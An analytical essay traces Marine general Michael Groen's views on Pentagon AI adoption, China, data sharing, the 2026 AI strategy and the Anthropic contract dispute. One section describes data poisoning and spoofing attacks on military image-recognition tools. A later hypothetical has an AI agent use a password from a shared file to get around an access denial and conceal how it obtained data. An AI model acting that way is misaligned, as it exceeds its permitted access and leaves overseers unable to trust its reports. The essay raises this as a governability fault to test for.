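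These figures show why China would want to lead in AI, but they don't measure its military strength. When a reporter asked Groen whether he agreed with Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, that China was perhaps two years behind, he called measuring the advantage "a very difficult undertaking". He saw the contest as one between the organizational efficiency of an autocracy and American innovation, and thought the United States needed to become more efficient without becoming less innovative.

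Work was willing to compare the two countries, and he concluded that the United States was ahead of China in AI overall. The commission had divided AI into six parts and judged that the United States led in talent, hardware and algorithms, while China led in data, applications and integration. Work considered the American strengths more important. He said the hardware lead was precarious, because the United States could go from two generations ahead to two behind if China seized Taiwan's chip factories. He also observed that by planning to lead the world by 2030, China was admitting that it didn't lead yet.

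### Obsolescence and attacks on AI

Ten days earlier, on March 30, Groen had named a different danger, telling an industry conference that "the biggest competitive threat is our own obsolescence," according to C4ISRNET (2021). He said his iPhone could do things in the Pentagon parking lot that a defense network could not. That month he also complained that the military was still flying hard drives to remote bases because that was more efficient than connecting its networks. This fits with his worry about China. The United States couldn't stop China from investing in AI, but it could replace its own old systems. If it didn't, Groen expected smaller, faster forces to beat its large, slow ones.

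Hicks announced one remedy on June 22, the AI and Data Acceleration initiative. Within 30 days, it would send data teams to all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Technical experts would follow within 60 to 90 days to help automate the commands' work, according to Seapower's *DoD Data Assistance Teams Going to Combatant Commanders in New AI Initiative*. Groen said the commands came first because they faced the toughest decisions and often had few tools for them.

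The iPhone is an imperfect model for a military network, which has to withstand jamming and protect war plans. Carrying data by airplane on a hard drive is slow, but a hacker can't reach the drive from another continent. Connecting everything would make the department faster but would also give an attacker more to reach.

When a reporter reminded Groen in April that the internet's builders had neglected security, he called protecting the new systems "certainly the top priority" in research and development and probably the largest effort. On October 8 he warned that AI would itself become a target as its use grew, according to the Department of Defense's *General Says Artificial Intelligence (AI) Will Play Important Role in Network Defense* (2021). In the same talk, which the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *General says artificial intelligence will play important role in network defense* also reports,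 he said "Our networks are weapons" and that the department had to protect them accordingly.

He named data poisoning and spoofing among the threats. In the drone example, an enemy could poison the training data by adding pictures of launchers labeled as buses, so that the tool learns to ignore launchers. An enemy could also spoof the finished tool by disguising a launcher so that the software misreads it. Work's answer to poisoning was to have friendly hackers attack the department's databases often and fix whatever they found. Groen said that commanders would have to understand an AI's limits and that operators should learn to wield an algorithm as they would a weapon.

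Defending the tool also takes time, because each new disguise may require retraining and the principle of reliability requires testing each retrained version. If the enemy changes its camouflage every week and a full test takes a month, the unit has to choose between a tested tool that is four disguises out of date and a current one that nobody has fully tested.

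## From the end of the JAIC to his commentary as a private citizen, 2022–2026

In one of his last appearances as director, at an Atlantic Council event on May 25, 2022, Groen said that people talked about killer robots but "the reality is much more mundane", according to C4ISRNET's *AI less about ‘killer robots,’ more about Pentagon transformation, Groen says*. He said AI extends what a person can do with data, just as a car extends what a person can do in the physical world. He saw trouble when new technology met old processes and organizations, and he thought many of the department's rules would have to change.

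This was a fair description of the JAIC's work, which mostly helped commanders make decisions. It is less reassuring about the department as a whole, because a mundane tool can have lethal effects. For example, software that only sorts intelligence reports may determine which building an officer considers attacking.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had counted at least 685 AI projects in the department as of April 2021, C4ISRNET reported. A handful were for major weapons systems. The number shows plenty of activity but is a poor measure of implementation, since a study that nobody fields counts as one project, and so does a tool that a whole division uses every morning. If each of the 685 had ten regular users, they would reach 6,850 people, about 0.2 percent of a workforce of three million. Merging two services' separate supply tools into one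 that both use would lower the count by one but bring the department closer to what Groen meant by scale.

By the time he spoke, the JAIC had only days left. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had announced in late 2021, was about to absorb it along with the Defense Digital Service, another technology team. Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at Lyft, would lead the new office. The merger made some sense on Groen's own terms, since he had said that nobody can do AI without a handle on their data, and the CDAO would be responsible for both AI and data.

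Groen retired that year and became an adviser. He "works with a range of technology companies", according to a biography from Marine Corps Logistics Command. The notes to TheMilVet Podcast's *AI, Warfighting, and What’s Next* name GroenTech, where he is strategic adviser, and Global Frontier Advisors, where he is a founding partner. Groen recommends that the Pentagon buy more commercial technology, and technology companies stand to gain if it does. He recommended this in uniform too, so the opinion didn't originate with his business, but he is no longer disinterested.

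### Tribes and exercises

Groen made his fullest later statement in a January 2025 interview, The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*. Asked about sharing information, he joked that the Pentagon's builders had foreseen the Space Force and given the building five corners, so that each service could back into one and protect its data and money from the others. He called this "tribalism" and traced it to the services' history of buying tanks, airplanes and ships, whereas now, he said, "we're not buying things – we're buying integration."

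The distinction helps explain why the problem persisted after the JAIC ended. The Navy will argue for a ship's budget because the ship belongs to it, but a link between Navy and Air Force data belongs to neither service, and each would rather the other paid for it.

Groen's remedy was practice, which he called "reps and sets". His model was the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), in which people from the department went to a combatant command, worked out which problems needed solving, then wrote the code and built the infrastructure to solve them. He said that after enough examples, people begin to think about the whole system.

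An exercise can expose problems that a meeting can't. Suppose an Air Force sensor finds a ship and a Marine missile battery needs its position. The two services have agreed in a meeting to share data, but during the exercise the battery's software rejects the Air Force's format, and somebody has to fix it that week. This also makes sense of an apparent contradiction in the interview, where Groen blames culture for the slow progress and then warns against fixating on "policy and technology and culture". He seems to have thought that people change their habits far more by solving problems together than by talking about habits.

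But once an exercise ends and the programmers go home, the repaired link lasts only if somebody has the money and the duty to maintain it. Groen had complained in 2021 about promising projects that never connected, and a series of successful demonstrations could easily produce more such projects. He also said that the department could fix its purchasing system "overnight if we had the political will", but that doesn't explain how anyone would build the political will.

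### A closed society with good enough chips

In the interview, Groen said that Chinese universities produced plenty of AI experts and good science, but that a closed society would apply the technology badly. He argued that AI depends on information moving between industries that may be unrelated, and that people can't innovate quickly if they have to check whether "the party guy" approves.

As a military example, he cited the Joint Sword exercises, which he described as rehearsals for seizing Taiwan. He believed Chinese forces repeated the same routes and landings because they could not think their way through an operation while carrying it out. He judged that they still lacked mature command and control, coordinated fires and resupply.

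Groen also warned against overconfidence. American officials took comfort in China's lack of the newest generations of chips, which are generally faster and more efficient. Groen replied that Huawei dominated global telecommunications without them, and that technology only has to be "fast enough to get the job done".

Groen recorded the interview before the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free chatbot that it said could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. By the time The Cipher Brief published the interview, the DeepSeek app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's store, and Alibaba, another Chinese company, had released a model that it said was even better. The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that China had worked around American limits on chip exports.

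That is good support for his warning about chips. It counts against a broad version of his first claim, since engineers under censorship had built products that Americans chose to download. But Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had harvested data from OpenAI's technology without authorization, and if it had, part of the achievement depended on information from a more open society. Groen had also said that the Chinese would have trouble applying AI, not that they couldn't build it, and a popular chatbot doesn't settle whether an army would have that trouble.

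The evidence on the military side is thin. Every military rehearses, and China may hold large exercises near Taiwan partly to intimidate it. Groen himself wanted American forces to improve through repetition. Repeating one plan is different from solving a new problem each time, but outside observers find it hard to tell which they are seeing because both involve airplanes and landing craft. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has seen its current forces improvise in combat.

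American judgments of who is ahead in applying AI have also differed. In 2021 the NSCAI put China ahead in integration, while the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy asserts that the United States leads in integrating AI into the military. The strategy offers no measurement, and its purpose was to rally the department. Groen's account of the five corners suggests another reason for caution, because an open society can also contain organizations that don't share information. In a war over Taiwan, the flow of data inside each military would matter more than the openness of its society, and Groen thought data moved badly inside the American military.

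### Language models and AI with "its own will"

Groen also said in the interview that the country was moving past "a fascination with large-language models", which are trained on huge amounts of text and power chatbots. He thought the companies and personalities behind them had become a soap opera. He said the conversation about AI as a scary thing that "has its own will" had once been useful, but "we have to be past that".

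Groen reasonably pointed out that language models are only one kind of AI. Intelligence agencies had long used other kinds to identify objects in images. He wanted people to ask whether the Air Force would let the Marine Corps use its data for an algorithm, which a better chatbot would not resolve.

The Pentagon nevertheless built much of its AI program around language models. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial models to its three million personnel (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A task force helped units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use the platform to streamline their work (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating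 Pentagon’s AI Transformation*), a role close to the one intended for Groen's fly-away teams.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had used Anthropic's language model Claude in combat during Operation Epic Fury. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform, which combines intelligence from many sources.

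Groen probably underrated language models. They let people who can't program ask software questions, which is some help to the "disadvantaged users" he had worried about in 2020. He was right that a model needs supporting data infrastructure. Claude was useful to Central Command partly because Maven had already gathered the data in one place.

His remark about will is harder to defend as worded. An officer might tell an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, to collect fuel figures from several bases. If one base's database denied it access, the agent could find someone's password in a shared file, log in and deliver the complete figures without the officer ever learning how it got them.

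None of this requires a will in the human sense. A system trained to finish tasks may treat a restriction as one more obstacle. On the best reading, Groen's point is that no such will is needed, and that talk of one makes people frightened or fatalistic when they should be testing the system and limiting what it can reach. But an officer whose software has just gone around a restriction has the same problem whether or not the software has a will. In a case like this, the worry that an AI might be "doing its own thing" describes a fault that engineers can test for and count, and it belongs under the department's own principle that AI should be governable.

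The fault is more serious at the scale Groen wanted. If three million people each gave an AI agent ten tasks a day, and the agent worked around a restriction in one task out of every 100,000, the department would have 300 cases a day, even though a single user would see one only every 27 years on average.

### The 2025 paper and the 2026 strategy

In September 2025, Groen wrote a short paper, *Reorienting Defense Technology Policy*, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group that he advised. The Pentagon was preparing a new National Defense Strategy, the document that sets its priorities, and Groen wanted the strategy to order the services to apply AI to "real" warfighting processes. The services had access to the technology, he wrote, but lacked "a strategic mandate and accountability". He asked for specific metrics and for leaders who would answer for the results,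 but he did not propose any metrics himself.

He also wanted more invention at the front, on the model of Ukraine, where soldiers had adapted drones and experimented with them close to the fighting. He said American troops had to push such ideas through the "soda straw" of the defense industry. Groen therefore asked the department to make technical knowledge and standards available to frontline forces. If an enemy jammed a unit's drones, for example, a technician with the radio's specifications might change the frequency that night, instead of reporting the problem and waiting for the manufacturer to send an update.

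With the freedom Groen wanted for front-line units, a hundred units may produce a hundred versions of the same drone, some of which interfere with each other. Common standards reduce the problem, but someone has to enforce them, which is hard to reconcile with that freedom. Ukraine's conditions for learning are also unusual. Its soldiers learn within days whether a change works because they are fighting the Russians, while an American unit in peacetime has to rely on exercises.

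The paper most sharply criticized the department's decision to place the CDAO under its research and engineering office. Groen saw this as a sign that leaders still treated AI as a research topic. The move also undid a gain from his time as JAIC director, when Congress required the JAIC to report to the deputy secretary.

Four months later, on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that gave Groen much of what he had asked for. In the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. It named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, and gave them six months to produce a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow them. One of the seven, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technologists to find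 new ways of fighting. The strategy also includes a version of Groen's 2020 warning about existing workflows, requiring the department to reinvent them rather than just add AI to them.

Hegseth went further on data than Groen had been able to as the JAIC's director, when he relied on committees and persuasion. Under the strategy, the CDAO can direct the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. This is a serious attempt to make offices share their data, provided that the under secretary sides with the CDAO.

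The CDAO stayed close to the research office, although its projects also report monthly to the deputy secretary. Groen's fear looks overdone here, because who runs an office may matter more than its place on the organizational chart. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has emphasized that the department historically under-deployed AI and needs to integrate it quickly.

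The strategy also calls for metrics of use and "mission impact", and makes them the main basis for deciding which AI tools get money. Use is much easier to measure than impact. Polishing 20 emails with a chatbot counts as 20 uses, while consulting a supply forecast once and saving a battery from running out of shells counts as one. If funding depends on the number of uses, units have a reason to use AI where it doesn't help. Measuring impact could correct this, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the tool.

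### Human judgment

In the notes to TheMilVet Podcast, the host summarizes Groen's view as being that AI improves commanders' judgment and does not replace them. The Department of War's January strategy mentions neither human judgment nor the five ethical principles. Its passage on "Responsible AI" concerns ideological "tuning" of models and companies' limits on military use. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI does and what people want from it.

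The strategy's silence does not cancel the older directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the strategy does require the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo, and it creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. It lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Since the directive is policy, not law, the wording at least leaves room for a waiver.

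The omission matters most for Agent Network, a project covering decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A person may approve the last step and still have little influence. If software ranks 300 possible targets and an officer has time to examine 20, the ranking has in effect ruled out the other 280. Groen's phrase about improving a commander's judgment is true in such a case only if the ranking is good and the officer can tell when it isn't.

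Groen had based trust in AI on testing. Under the strategy, the department is expected to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. Groen also wanted faster implementation, but he doesn't appear to have said whether he would accept less testing to get it.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The new name contrasts sharply with Groen's word "mundane", since in research superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds human intelligence. In November the Pentagon declined to say who was running the Maven program, although military use of Maven had surged that year. Groen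 had asked for accountable leaders, but outsiders could no longer tell who was leading Maven. Vincent quoted a former military official who warned that secrecy raised the risk of misuse.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argued that a company's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

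Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The judge called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case.

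Meanwhile the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Groen does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. In his older remarks, he said that systems should earn trust through testing, but he did not say whether a system's maker or its user should set the limits.

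Groen returned to the need to guide new technology with human judgment and values in *What Intelligence Owes Marines in the Fight*, a podcast published on November 5, according to the episode notes (Groen and Sampson, 2026). He also recalled how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, his division's analysis of an unfinished highway persuaded General Jim Mattis to change the plan of advance. A modern image-recognition program might well find such a highway, but Mattis also had to believe the people who told him about it, and Groen traced that trust to years of earlier work in Marine intelligence.
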